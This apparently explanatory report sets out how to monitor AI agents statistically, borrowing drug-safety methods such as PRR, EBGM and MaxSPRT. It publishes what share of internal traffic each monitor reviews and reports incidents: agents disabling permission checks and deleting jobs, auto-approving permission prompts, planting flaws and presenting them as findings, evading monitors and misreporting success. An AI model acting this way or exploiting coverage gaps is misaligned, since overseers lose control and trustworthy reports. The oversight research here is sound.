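Storing data for longer makes detection easier but reduces privacy. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because it caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is a real loss of privacy for customers who have agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing.

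Several remedies would sacrifice less privacy. The developer could add a small cluster's count to the next broader category instead of discarding it, so that the events remain in the total. It could also set a lower minimum for severe behaviors defined in advance and restrict those results to a few authorized investigators. Collecting data for longer helps too, since a group that is too small after one week may be large enough after two months, but the behavior could do damage in the meantime.

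For routine counts, a developer may not need the text, only a record of the tool, category, model version and outcome. The developer can then add random noise to each count before analysts receive it, a technique called differential privacy. If each user can raise a count by at most one, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 1, the noise is usually one or two events. A rise from 5 affected users to 50 would still be clear, but the count would reveal little about whether any particular person was among them. This works for a fixed list of categories, but if events are grouped into clusters, the existence of a cluster could expose the only customer in it.

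A customer's software could also link calls into sessions without using names, by attaching the same random label to every call in a session and a new label to the calls in the next. Anthropic urges the industry to work together on such methods.

### How much use was there, and how much of it did anyone review?

A count needs a denominator, and the total number of sessions is often a poor one. Suppose agents delete shared branches in 100 of 10 million sessions, or 1 in 100,000. If only 500,000 of those sessions involved a shared server, the rate among sessions where the deletion was possible is 1 in 5,000. If people then use the agent to write letters in 10 million more sessions, the rate per session halves, although the agent is still as likely to delete a shared branch when it can. The denominator should therefore include only the sessions or tool calls in which the event could have happened,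 as far as the developer can identify them.

Developers also review only part of their traffic, because running a second model over everything is expensive. If a developer reviews a random share s of the traffic, each occurrence of a behavior escapes review with probability 1 − s. If it occurs k times and the draws are independent, all k escape with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, so the chance of reviewing at least one is

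1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Times the behavior occurs (k) | 1% of traffic reviewed | 10% of traffic reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
| 30 | 26% | 96% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

For a 95% chance, the behavior has to occur about 3/s times, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. This is roughly 300 times when s is 1% and 30 times when s is 10%.

A review may recognize only a share d of the events it covers, in which case s × d replaces s in the formula. In a very small test, Anthropic planted five transcripts of simulated attacks in a day's traffic, and its second filtering stage surfaced four of them. With d at 80% and 10% of traffic reviewed, the behavior would have to occur 36 times for a 95% chance of detection, up from 29 with perfect recognition.

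Anthropic has published the shares of its staff's Claude use that it reviews. One monitor receives only the model's reply, including its written reasoning, and another also receives the prompt. The *Alignment Risk Update* gave the shares in April 2026, and according to the blog post on the August Risk Report, that report gave the same figures. The last column applies the formula to each share and assumes that the monitor recognizes any dangerous behavior it reviews.

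| Traffic within Anthropic | What the monitor receives | Share reviewed | Occurrences needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Reply | All | 1 |
| Other replies with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Reply | 5% | 59 |
| Actions from the most common agent software | Prompt and reply | 25% | 11 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and reply | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
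| Remaining traffic | Prompt and reply | 0.02% | about 15,000 |

Anything that the reply-only monitor flags also goes to the prompt-and-reply monitor. Longer sessions are also more likely to be sampled. At a 25% sampling rate, the monitor has a 94% chance of seeing at least one action from a ten-action session, and the prompt for a late action usually contains much of what came before. By August, about half of the text from the common agent software reached the prompt-and-reply monitor at some point. After filtering, researchers read roughly 50 transcripts a week.

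Coverage is much thinner outside the common software. The blog post reports that the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all took place on traffic sampled at 0.2%. It also describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored. Where s is zero, as it was here, the formula gives zero however often the behavior occurs. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started helpers with their permission checks switched off. One of the helpers deleted many jobs, and people found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* later announced that offline monitoring, which reviews actions after they happen, had expanded to most other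 internal use of agents built on its leading models.

Simply adding up the events found is also misleading when groups are sampled at different rates, because each event stands for about 1/s events in its group, where s is the share sampled. Ten events from traffic sampled at 25% stand for about 40, while a single event from traffic sampled at 0.2% stands for about 500. The second estimate is extremely rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 2,800. Still, relying on the raw counts would wrongly place most of the problem in the well-monitored group. The weights apply only to random samples, so each record should also show whether the monitor drew it at random or received it because of an earlier flag.

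### Reading the published rates

The Mythos Preview system card gives rates per completion. A completion is one reply by the model, and an agent produces many in a session. The rates cover monitored use inside Anthropic, mostly of earlier versions of the model. Attempts to get around a restriction occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions, as did starting helper agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended. In one case, the model wrote a script that simulated a keypress so that a helper's permission requests would be approved automatically. Clearly dishonest behavior was rarer, at under 0.0002%. For example, the model planted security flaws in software it had been asked to inspect and then presented them as discoveries. Unauthorized data transfers were also below 0.0002%. If there were a million completions a day, 0.01% would be 100 events and 0.0002% would be two.

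Anthropic measured behavior during training by episode, which is a whole task. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. This 0.01% is not comparable with the 0.01% of completions because the units differ.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that, of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, about 2% contained a severe case of evading a monitor and about 2% a severe case of misrepresenting success. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. The percentages alone don't show which study found the higher rate, because 2% of sessions and 0.01% of completions can be the same frequency. If a session has 200 completions (an invented figure) and each has an independent 0.01% chance of an event, the share of sessions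 with at least one event is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If the events come in bursts of 15, like the blocked deletions, the share falls to about 0.13%. The studies looked at different behaviors and users, so this calculation doesn't show that their results agree.

Later models have similar published rates. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that attempts to get around safety checks or network restrictions, together with rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, comparable to Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 started helpers with permission checks disabled at a rate below 0.01%. These figures are upper limits, so they are nearly useless for tracking trends. A behavior's rate could fall from 0.009% to 0.001% between two models, or rise by as much, and the published figure would still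 be "fewer than 0.01%". To tell whether a new model is more reckless than the last, people outside the company would need the number of events and the number of completions reviewed.

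## Finding behaviors that are over-represented for one model or setting

Once a developer has counts by category, it can look for behaviors that are unusually common with one model version or permission setting. Drug regulators handle a similar problem by measuring disproportionality, which is how much larger an event's share of reports is for one product than for others. The calculation needs only the reports, but because it ignores how much people used each product, it can make a model version look worse than it is. The agent counts below are invented.

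### The two-by-two table

Rifabutin is an antibiotic used against tuberculosis and related infections, and uveitis is an inflammation inside the eye. Grieve, in *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance*, sorts a database of side-effect reports into four groups:

| | Uveitis | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifabutin | 41 | 14 | 55 |
| All other drugs | 754 | 591,958 | 592,712 |

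Uveitis accounts for 75% of the reports about rifabutin but only 0.13% of the reports about other drugs. The first share divided by the second is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), here 586. If a, b, c and d are the four counts, read from left to right and top to bottom, the formula is

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

A PRR of 1 means the event makes up the same share of reports for the drug as for all other drugs. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed the measure in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, using reports from the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors and others report suspected side effects.

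The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d)/(b × c)

The reporting odds ratio for rifabutin and uveitis is about 2,300. It differs so much from the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) because uveitis makes up most of the rifabutin reports. The two measures are nearly equal when an event is a small share of the records for every product.

The ROR has the advantage of being the same whether the table is read by rows or by columns. Tan and colleagues define the PRR in the other direction, comparing rifabutin's share of the uveitis reports with its share of all other reports. With that definition, the same four counts give a PRR of about 2,180 instead of 586, but the ROR doesn't change. PRRs from two sources are therefore comparable only if both use the same definition.

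Suppose a monitor has blocked 200,000 tool calls, some by a new model version and the rest by older ones. One of its rules covers credential searching, where an agent looks for passwords or access keys that nobody gave it.

| | Credential searching | All other blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 60 | 19,940 | 20,000 |
| Older versions | 180 | 179,820 | 180,000 |

Credential searching makes up 0.3% of the new version's blocks and 0.1% of the older versions' blocks, so the PRR is 3.0. The ROR is 3.01. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the PRR is

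exp(ln PRR ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)))

which here runs from 2.2 to 4.0. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, provided the 60 blocks are not mostly retries from a few sessions.

The other common measures start from an expected count. The new version has 10% of all blocks, so if it were no more inclined to search for credentials than the others, it should also have about 10% of the 240 blocks for credential searching:

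E = 20,000 × 240/200,000 = 24

The observed count O is 60, which is 2.5 times the expected count. This ratio is lower than the PRR because the 240 blocks include the new version's own 60.

The information component (IC) expresses the ratio of observed to expected on a scale of doublings. An IC of 0 means that the two are equal, 1 means twice as many events as expected, and 2 means four times as many. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, proposed a simple correction for small counts, and the IC now often includes it as half an event added to each side:

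IC = log₂[(O + 0.5)/(E + 0.5)]

For the new version this is log₂(60.5/24.5), or about 1.30. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a class of diabetes drugs, gives an approximation for the lower end of the 95% interval:

IC − 3.3/√(O + 0.5) − 2/(O + 0.5)^1.5

The result here is 0.88, which corresponds to about 1.8 times the expected number.

### Why small counts need shrinkage

Adding half an event to each count barely changes the ratio of 60 to 24. But if another behavior occurred 3 times when the expected count was 0.1, the same addition lowers the ratio from 30 to 3.5/0.6, or about 5.8. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls estimates based on few events toward "no difference".

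Shrinkage is necessary because a developer would be searching thousands of combinations at once. If 10,000 combinations of version and behavior each had an expected count of 0.01, about 100 of them would contain at least one event by chance alone, and each of those would have a raw ratio of at least 100. Sorting by raw ratio would place these chance results at the top, far above the 60 credential searches.

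The added halves have a justification in Bayesian statistics, which combines a starting assumption with the data. Tan and colleagues start by assuming that the true ratio averages 1, and give that assumption the weight of half an event. For one event against 0.01 expected, the estimate becomes (1 + 0.5)/(0.01 + 0.5), or 2.94, instead of 100. Grieve contrasts that case with 100 events against 1 expected, which has the same raw ratio but far more evidence behind it. The same formula reduces that ratio only to 67.

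The halves are the same for every database. The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) instead takes the amount of shrinkage from the data. The method behind it, the gamma-Poisson shrinker, dates from 1999 and works as follows:

1. Each combination has an unknown true ratio λ, and its count varies randomly around λ × E, following a Poisson distribution.
2. The true ratios across the whole table come from two groups. Most belong to an ordinary group with ratios near 1, and a few belong to an exceptional group with higher ones. A gamma distribution, which is a flexible curve for positive numbers, describes each group.
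3. A computer finds the sizes and shapes of the two groups that make all the counts in the table most probable.
4. For each combination, the analyst then updates this overall picture with the combination's own count. A gamma distribution with parameters α and β becomes one with α + O and β + E, and the probability of belonging to each group changes too.
5. The EBGM is the geometric mean of λ after the update.

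If Q is the updated probability that the combination belongs to the ordinary group, then

EBGM = exp{Q × [ψ(α₁ + O) − ln(β₁ + E)] + (1 − Q) × [ψ(α₂ + O) − ln(β₂ + E)]}

where ψ is the digamma function, which for all but the smallest numbers is close to the logarithm.

The table below applies this to an invented fit in which 95% of combinations are ordinary (α₁ = β₁ = 10, an average ratio of 1) and 5% are exceptional (α₂ = 1 and β₂ = 0.2, an average ratio of 5).

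| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | With halves added | EBGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| 60 | 24 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 67 | 84 |

The EBGM shrinks the estimate more than the added halves do after one event, but less after three. After one event, the combination has an 81% probability of being ordinary. After three, that probability falls to 13%, so the estimate moves most of the way toward the exceptional group.

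The UK's drug regulator, the MHRA, switched from the PRR to the EBGM. It warns that a small dataset, or one with only a few drugs, can produce false signals for rarer events. A developer with six model versions has much less data to learn from than a regulator with thousands of drugs, so the fixed halves may be the safer choice at first.

Shrinkage also lowers the rank of real problems that have only just begun. If three agents have tried to switch off a security system, someone should read those three records whatever the estimate is. Grieve says that three to five reports can raise a signal for a rare event, but that there is no general rule.

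### Shares against rates

All of these measures compare blocks with other blocks. Suppose the developer now looks up how many tool calls each group of versions made.

| | New version | Older versions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 50 million | 150 million |
| All blocks | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| All blocks per million calls | 400 | 1,200 |
| Blocks for credential searching | 60 | 180 |
| Blocks for credential searching per million calls | 1.2 | 1.2 |

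The monitor blocks the new version for credential searching exactly as often as the older ones. The PRR is 3.0 only because the new version has a third as many blocks overall. It might, for example, have stopped proposing the careless deletions that caused most of the older versions' blocks, which would be an improvement.

A little algebra explains the result. A behavior's share of the blocks is its rate per call divided by the rate of all blocks per call. So

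PRR = (ratio of the behavior's rates)/(ratio of the overall block rates)

With the numbers above, this is 1.0 divided by 1/3, or 3.0. Collecting more data would only narrow the confidence interval around 3.0, and shrinkage would not help either, because small counts do not cause the false signal.

The opposite error is more dangerous. A measure based on shares can't detect an increase that is proportional across all behaviors. Suppose a new version attempted every kind of forbidden action three times as often as its predecessors. In 50 million calls it would have 180,000 blocks, 180 of them for credential searching. The older versions had the same counts in 150 million calls, so the PRR would be exactly 1.0 for credential searching and for every other behavior.

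Drug regulators know about this limitation. *The evolving role of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2024) notes that the use of such results to measure risk is debated. But regulators often have little choice, and rates have problems too. Grieve points out that even when prescription figures exist, comparing reports per prescription can mislead, because new drugs and publicity both attract extra reports. Comparing each side effect's share of a drug's reports can cancel out some of this bias. If doctors report everything about a new drug twice as readily, its reports double but each side effect's share stays the same.

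The same applies to an agent's monitor. If an update makes the monitor twice as likely to block anything the new version does, every rate doubles and no share changes. It therefore helps to calculate both. The rate should come first wherever the developer knows the exposure and the monitor treated both versions alike, because people care about how often the behavior happens, and the rate measures that. If the share has risen and the rate has not, the cause is probably a change in the other blocks. If every rate has risen and the shares have not changed, either the monitor has changed or the model has become worse in every category, and a developer can't tell which from the counts alone.

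Someone who has records of problems but not of ordinary use can calculate only shares. This applies to a researcher with a collection of public incident reports, or a company that has saved its employees' complaints but not its logs.

### What 6.3% and 2.4% can tell us

Readers can mistake published percentages for rates when they are shares. In August 2026 Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in Claude Code. It used sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyze their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live company database.

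Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, and Anthropic presented it as evidence that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions.

The denominator in both percentages is flagged sessions. To learn how often serious harm occurs in each mode, we would also need to know how often the pipeline flags a session:

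flagged sessions with serious harm, per million sessions = flagged sessions per million × share with serious harm

Anthropic did not publish the flagging rate for either mode. The table below tries out some invented ones.

| Manual sessions flagged, per million | Auto mode sessions flagged, per million | Manual sessions with serious harm, per million | Auto mode sessions with serious harm, per million |
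|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 63 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 2,625 | 63 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 63 | 96 |

Auto mode has a lower rate than manual approval as long as the pipeline flags its sessions less than about 2.6 times as often (6.3/2.4). The flagging rates could differ in either direction. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, and a longer session contains more actions that could trigger a flag. But the monitor also stops some dangerous actions before they run, which should leave fewer sessions worth flagging. A ratio above 2.6 would be large, but it could occur if auto mode sessions are several times as long. In that case, a rate per action would be a fairer comparison than a rate per session.

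The 6.3% and 2.4% can therefore help a reviewer decide which flagged sessions to read first, but they don't establish which mode is safer overall. Serious harm is more common among the flagged manual sessions.

Anthropic's study of human reviewers is better evidence for auto mode because it has a proper denominator, the 1,053 planted commands that both the testers and the monitor judged. The monitor blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the monitor let through. However, the experiment measures the ability to stop dangerous commands, not how often they appear in normal work.

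### How one common event hides others

Shares must add up to 100%, so a large number of one kind of event lowers the share of everything else. Drug-safety specialists call this masking.

For example, suppose the new version really is worse, and its 20,000 blocks came from about 16.7 million calls instead of 50 million. It then has as many blocks per call as the older versions but three times as many for credential searching, 3.6 per million calls against 1.2, so the PRR of 3.0 is correct. Then a faulty rule starts blocking harmless software installations and adds 40,000 blocks to the new version's total. Credential searching falls from 0.3% to 0.1% of its blocks, and the PRR drops to 1.0, which removes the signal even though the agent behaves as before.

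Leaving the installations out of the table and recalculating fixes this. A developer could routinely repeat the analysis without the few largest categories and check whether anything new appears. The number of installations the monitor stopped doesn't affect the rate per call, which is 60 blocks in 16.7 million calls either way.

Masking can also come from the versions used for comparison. Suppose one of the older versions had a known flaw that caused 1,800 more blocks for credential searching. The share for older versions would rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and the new version's PRR would fall from 3.0 to about 0.28, making it look unusually safe. The rate would also be misleading if the developer pooled all the older versions. It is better to compare the new version with each older one separately, or at least to leave out any version with a known problem.

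The MHRA lists high-profile safety issues among the causes of masking. It also analyzes vaccines separately from other medicines, because some reactions are so common in vaccine reports that they would distort the comparison.

The IC can miss an over-represented behavior when one model version accounts for most of a product's traffic. Regulators rarely face this problem, because even a popular drug is a small part of a national database, but a new model version may soon reach that share. Suppose the new version has grown to 180,000 of the 200,000 blocks, 540 of them for credential searching, and the older versions have 20 such blocks among their remaining 20,000. The shares are still 0.3% and 0.1%, and the PRR is still 3.0, with an interval from 1.9 to 4.7. But the expected count is now 90% of 560, or 504, and the IC is only 0.10. The lower end of its interval is just below zero, so an analyst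 relying on it would not flag the behavior.

This happens because the new version's own events now make up nearly all of the expected count. A version with 90% of the records can never have more than 1/0.9, or 1.11, times its expected count, even if every event belongs to it. The developer can avoid this by calculating the expected count from the older versions alone. At their rate of 0.1%, the new version's 180,000 blocks would contain 180 events, so the 540 observed are a clear excess.

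### How well the measures find known side effects

Regulators can test these measures on known side effects. When Evans and colleagues applied the PRR to 15 newly marketed drugs with many reports, it produced 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the illness being treated, and 17% needed further evaluation. The 70% is good evidence that the method picks up real effects, but regulators learn nothing new from those signals. The useful part of the list was the 17% that needed further evaluation, about 80 signals, and some of those were presumably false.

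The largest comparison here is *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases* (Candore, Juhlin and colleagues, 2015), which tested 15 detection procedures, built on five different measures, in seven databases, using 220 products with lists of known side effects. No procedure was best everywhere. The choice of measure had no appreciable effect on achievable performance, but the threshold for calling something a signal had a large effect. So a developer can choose among the PRR, ROR, IC and EBGM mainly for convenience, except in special cases, such as when one version dominates the traffic. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, which summarizes the European research project behind this work, recommends setting the threshold by weighing early detection against the number of signals that staff can investigate.

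Candore and colleagues also found that precision, the fraction of signals that are real, falls over a product's lifetime regardless of the method. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* attributes this to causes including more numerous and varied reports, wider use of the drug and publicity. Model versions have shorter lives than drugs, but a developer that pools years of old versions into its comparison group could see a similar decline.

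Another way to score a method is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen real side effect above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *An MCEM Framework for Drug Safety Signal Detection and Combination*, the standard empirical Bayes score had an average AUC of 0.68 across four serious conditions in US reports. It did worst on heart attacks, at 0.58, not much better than guessing. This may be partly because heart attacks are common in people who take no suspect drug.

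These scores are modest, and they may still overstate how well the methods work. Once a side effect is well known, doctors look for it and report it more, which makes it easier to find in the data. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* lists known reactions with dates, so testers can use only reports from before a reaction became known. Tests on agent logs need the same precaution, because a developer that has just discovered a behavior will often write a new monitor rule for it, which will raise the count.

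The gains from newer methods vary. Adding a simulation step to the empirical Bayes score raised the average AUC in the US reports from 0.68 to 0.72. The gain was large for kidney failure (0.69 to 0.82) and bleeding in the upper digestive tract (0.66 to 0.77), but performance on liver injury fell slightly. *Towards early detection of adverse drug reactions* added information about each drug's chemical structure, because similar molecules may have similar side effects. This raised the AUC for severe allergic reactions from 0.78 to 0.80 but barely changed it for inflammation of the pancreas. Agent monitoring might similarly share information between versions trained from the same base model, which could help in the first days after a release, when the new version has few records of its own.

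*Methods for drug safety signal detection* reviewed seven studies that compared methods on medical records instead of side-effect reports, with average AUCs between 0.47 and 0.81. The highest AUC, 0.86, came from a machine-learning method outside those seven, which learned from examples of known side effects in medical records. A developer could train a similar method on confirmed incidents, but would need many more than the 52 real cases Anthropic used to evaluate its monitor.

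Some newer work addresses problems other than ranking. Tan and colleagues describe tests that account for the number of events examined. In the agent example, an analyst would randomly assign the new version's 20,000 blocks to behavior categories, in proportion to how common each category is overall. The analyst would repeat this thousands of times and record the largest excess in each run, to see how large an excess chance alone can produce anywhere in the table. An observed excess larger than 95% of these simulated maximums would deserve attention. This corrects for examining many categories in one table, but not for checking the table again every day.

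Tan and colleagues also discuss combinations that cannot occur, such as a pill and a reaction at an injection site. A table full of zero counts from such combinations can distort the fit behind the EBGM, and they recommend checking for this first. A developer knows which tools each product offers, so it can easily leave impossible combinations out of the table. For example, it can leave out deleting a branch with a command for an agent that cannot run commands.

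The most flexible recent methods detect signals about as well as the older ones, but they estimate the strength of an association better and give a range for it. Two behaviors might both have an estimated ratio of 1.5, one with a range from 1.45 to 1.65 and the other from 1.05 to 4.95. The first is almost certainly modestly over-represented, while the second could be barely over-represented or nearly five times as common as expected. If the second behavior is dangerous, it is the one to investigate first.

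Calculating the measures separately for each subgroup is simpler than any of these improvements and may help more. The European project found that doing this for patients grouped by age and by country worked better than adjusting for those groups and reporting one combined result. Agent activity might be grouped by tool or type of task, as long as each group is large enough to give useful counts.

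The AUCs from drug safety can't be assumed to apply to agent logs. Candore and colleagues found that a method's performance depends on the database, and they advise testing it on the database where it will be used. A developer would have to compile its own list of behaviors known to be more common in particular versions and behaviors known not to be, then count how many of each its chosen measure flags.

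## Watching counts over time without too many false alarms

A developer that compares every model version on every behavior, and repeats the comparison daily, will get alarms even if nothing has changed. These false alarms come both from testing many pairs of version and behavior and from testing each pair repeatedly. Standard corrections exist for both problems, but they make real changes take longer to detect. The agent counts below are again invented.

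### Thousands of pairs at once

Suppose a developer compares ten versions on 500 behaviors and tests each of the 5,000 version-behavior pairs at the 5% level. A pair with no real increase has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, so if no pair had a real increase, chance would produce about 5,000 × 0.05 = 250 alarms. If 50 pairs had real increases and the tests caught them all, there would be about 298 alarms, and five in six would be false. Tan and colleagues warn that the usual intervals for the PRR and ROR, which treat each pair separately, can produce too many false signals.

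The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A pair would then need a p-value below 0.00001, where the p-value is the chance of a count at least this high if there were no real increase. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real increases. A developer can usually tolerate a few false alarms, as long as they don't crowd out the real ones.

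Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the average share of alarms that are false. For the 5,000 pairs, their procedure works as follows:

1. Calculate a p-value for each pair.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the share of false alarms to tolerate on average, say 10%.
4. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.10 × 1/5,000, the second smallest with 0.10 × 2/5,000, and so on.
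5. Find the last p-value that is no higher than its limit, and flag that pair and every pair before it.

If the 60th pair is the last to pass, its limit is 0.10 × 60/5,000 = 0.0012. Chance alone would put about 5,000 × 0.0012 = 6 pairs below that limit, which is 10% of the 60 flagged.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied their procedure at 5% to a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial reported 15 comparisons of deaths, bleeding and other events, nine of them with p-values below 0.05. Three of these are significant under the Bonferroni correction. Under Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, a fourth is also significant, the reduction in deaths, because its p-value of 0.0095 is below the limit of 0.05 × 4/15 = 0.013.

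The guarantee holds for independent tests and, according to *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, for positively correlated ones. Rates per tool call may well be positively correlated, since a stricter monitor raises many of them together. The guarantee may not cover shares of all blocks, because one share can rise only if others fall. A stricter version of the procedure works with any correlation, but with 5,000 pairs it divides every limit by about nine.

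The 10% also applies only to a single list. If the developer makes a new list every day, real increases tend to reappear, while many of the false alarms are new. The share of false alarms among all pairs flagged in a month can therefore be much higher than 10%. *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases*, which describes a European system for studying medicines in pregnancy, calls expert prioritization of the signals the most important step after the statistics.

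### Testing again every day

Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm even for a single pair. If a developer tests each day's count separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Testing the running total instead increases the chance more slowly, because today's total shares most of its data with yesterday's. But ten tests at equal intervals still have about a 19% chance of a false alarm, and that chance keeps growing with more tests.

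A sequential test uses a threshold that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. Researchers have used such tests routinely since 2005 in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a CDC project that draws on the health records of about nine million Americans. They began with Abraham Wald's test, which compares the hypothesis of no increase with that of an increase whose size is fixed in advance. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that this test gave contradictory results for one vaccine, depending on whether the researchers looked for a 20% increase or a doubling.

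If 120 events occur when 100 are expected, the data are about 6.5 times as likely under a 20% increase as under no increase. But they are about 20 million times less likely under a doubling than under no increase, so a test for a doubling would indicate no problem.

The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which estimates the size of the increase from the data. For c events against μ expected, with c above μ, the statistic is

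c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

If c is no higher than μ, the statistic is zero. For 8 events when 3 were expected, it is 8 × ln(8/3) − 5, or about 2.85. Because the statistic is a natural logarithm, this value means the data are about 17 times as likely at the observed rate as at the expected rate.

Whether 2.85 is enough depends on how long the monitoring is planned to last. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact thresholds that keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% for monitoring periods measured by the number of events expected if there is no increase.

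| Length of monitoring, in expected events | Threshold if one event can raise an alarm | Threshold if an alarm needs at least four events |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.30 | 2.62 |
| 10 | 3.47 | 2.92 |
| 20 | 3.63 | 3.18 |
| 100 | 3.95 | 3.64 |

With a minimum of four events, a statistic of 2.85 raises an alarm if the developer planned to monitor until 5 expected events, but not if it planned for 10. A single test would have given a p-value of 1.2% and raised an alarm either way. The developer has to fix the monitoring length in advance, because choosing it afterwards would let the developer decide whether there is an alarm. If a ninth event followed immediately, the statistic would jump to 3.89 and raise an alarm under both plans.

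Without a minimum number of events, a single event can raise an alarm if it comes early enough, such as when only about 0.01 events were expected. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of three to six. Not raising alarms on one or two events allows a lower threshold later, which improves the chance of detecting a real increase and often shortens the time to detect it.

A developer can also find a threshold by simulation. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. A computer generates, say, a million monitoring periods with no real increase and records the highest value the statistic reaches in each. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these maximums exceed.

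### A vaccine signal after 43,000 doses

US regulators licensed MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, in 2005. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* describes how the Vaccine Safety Datalink monitored it. From 2007, researchers ran MaxSPRT every week on six outcomes, including seizures, in the 42 days after vaccination among children aged 12 to 23 months. They took the expected number of seizures from Datalink records for 2000 to 2006, when children received the older measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, with or without a chickenpox vaccine. The threshold kept the chance of a false alarm below 5% over several years of weekly tests.

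After about 43,000 doses, the system signaled an increase in seizures. CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* reports that the first follow-up found nine febrile seizures (convulsions caused by fever) per 10,000 vaccinations with the combined vaccine, MMRV, and four per 10,000 with separate injections. In February 2008 the committee withdrew its preference for MMRV. The final estimate, based on about twice as many doses, was that MMRV carried 1.98 times the risk of separate injections (interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses.

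The extra seizures all fell between days 7 and 10. In one analysis, which used later days for comparison, MMRV multiplied the odds of a seizure by 1.92 on those four days but by only 1.3 over the full period up to day 42. An agent's risk could be similarly concentrated, perhaps in the last hour of very long sessions, and a count over whole sessions would dilute it.

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports that this was the only real finding among ten signals in three years. The project was monitoring five vaccines with five to seven outcomes each, or roughly 30 vaccine-outcome pairs. If each pair had a 5% chance of a false alarm, one or two false alarms would have been expected. There were nine, so most probably had causes other than chance. Yih and colleagues list several possible causes, including imprecise background rates, changes in how doctors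 coded diagnoses and unsuitable comparison groups.

Schuemie and colleagues measured how much such errors matter. Every month for nine months, they tested the 2009 swine flu vaccine for increases in 93 conditions it should not cause, such as a bruised toe. With expected counts from the previous year, 28.0% of these conditions raised an alarm. MaxSPRT reduced this only to 18.3%. They then measured how far the ratios for these conditions strayed from 1 and included errors of that size in the simulations that set the threshold, which reduced false alarms to 5.4%. The higher threshold also misses more real effects. When they compared the vaccinated people with themselves at other times, the false alarm rate was 4.3% even without any correction.

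A developer could run the same check on its own system by comparing ordinary weeks in which neither the model nor anything around it changed. If far more than 5% of those comparisons raise an alarm, the developer's expected counts are not good enough.

### When the rate changes later

MaxSPRT uses the total count since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a change that comes late. Suppose an agent is blocked 5 times a day for searching for credentials, exactly as expected, for 100 days. Then new instructions double the rate to 10. If the developer planned to monitor for 200 days, or 1,000 expected events, and requires at least four events before raising an alarm, the threshold is 4.11. If the counts stay close to their averages, the statistic reaches the threshold about 14 days after the change, because the first 500 events dilute the increase.

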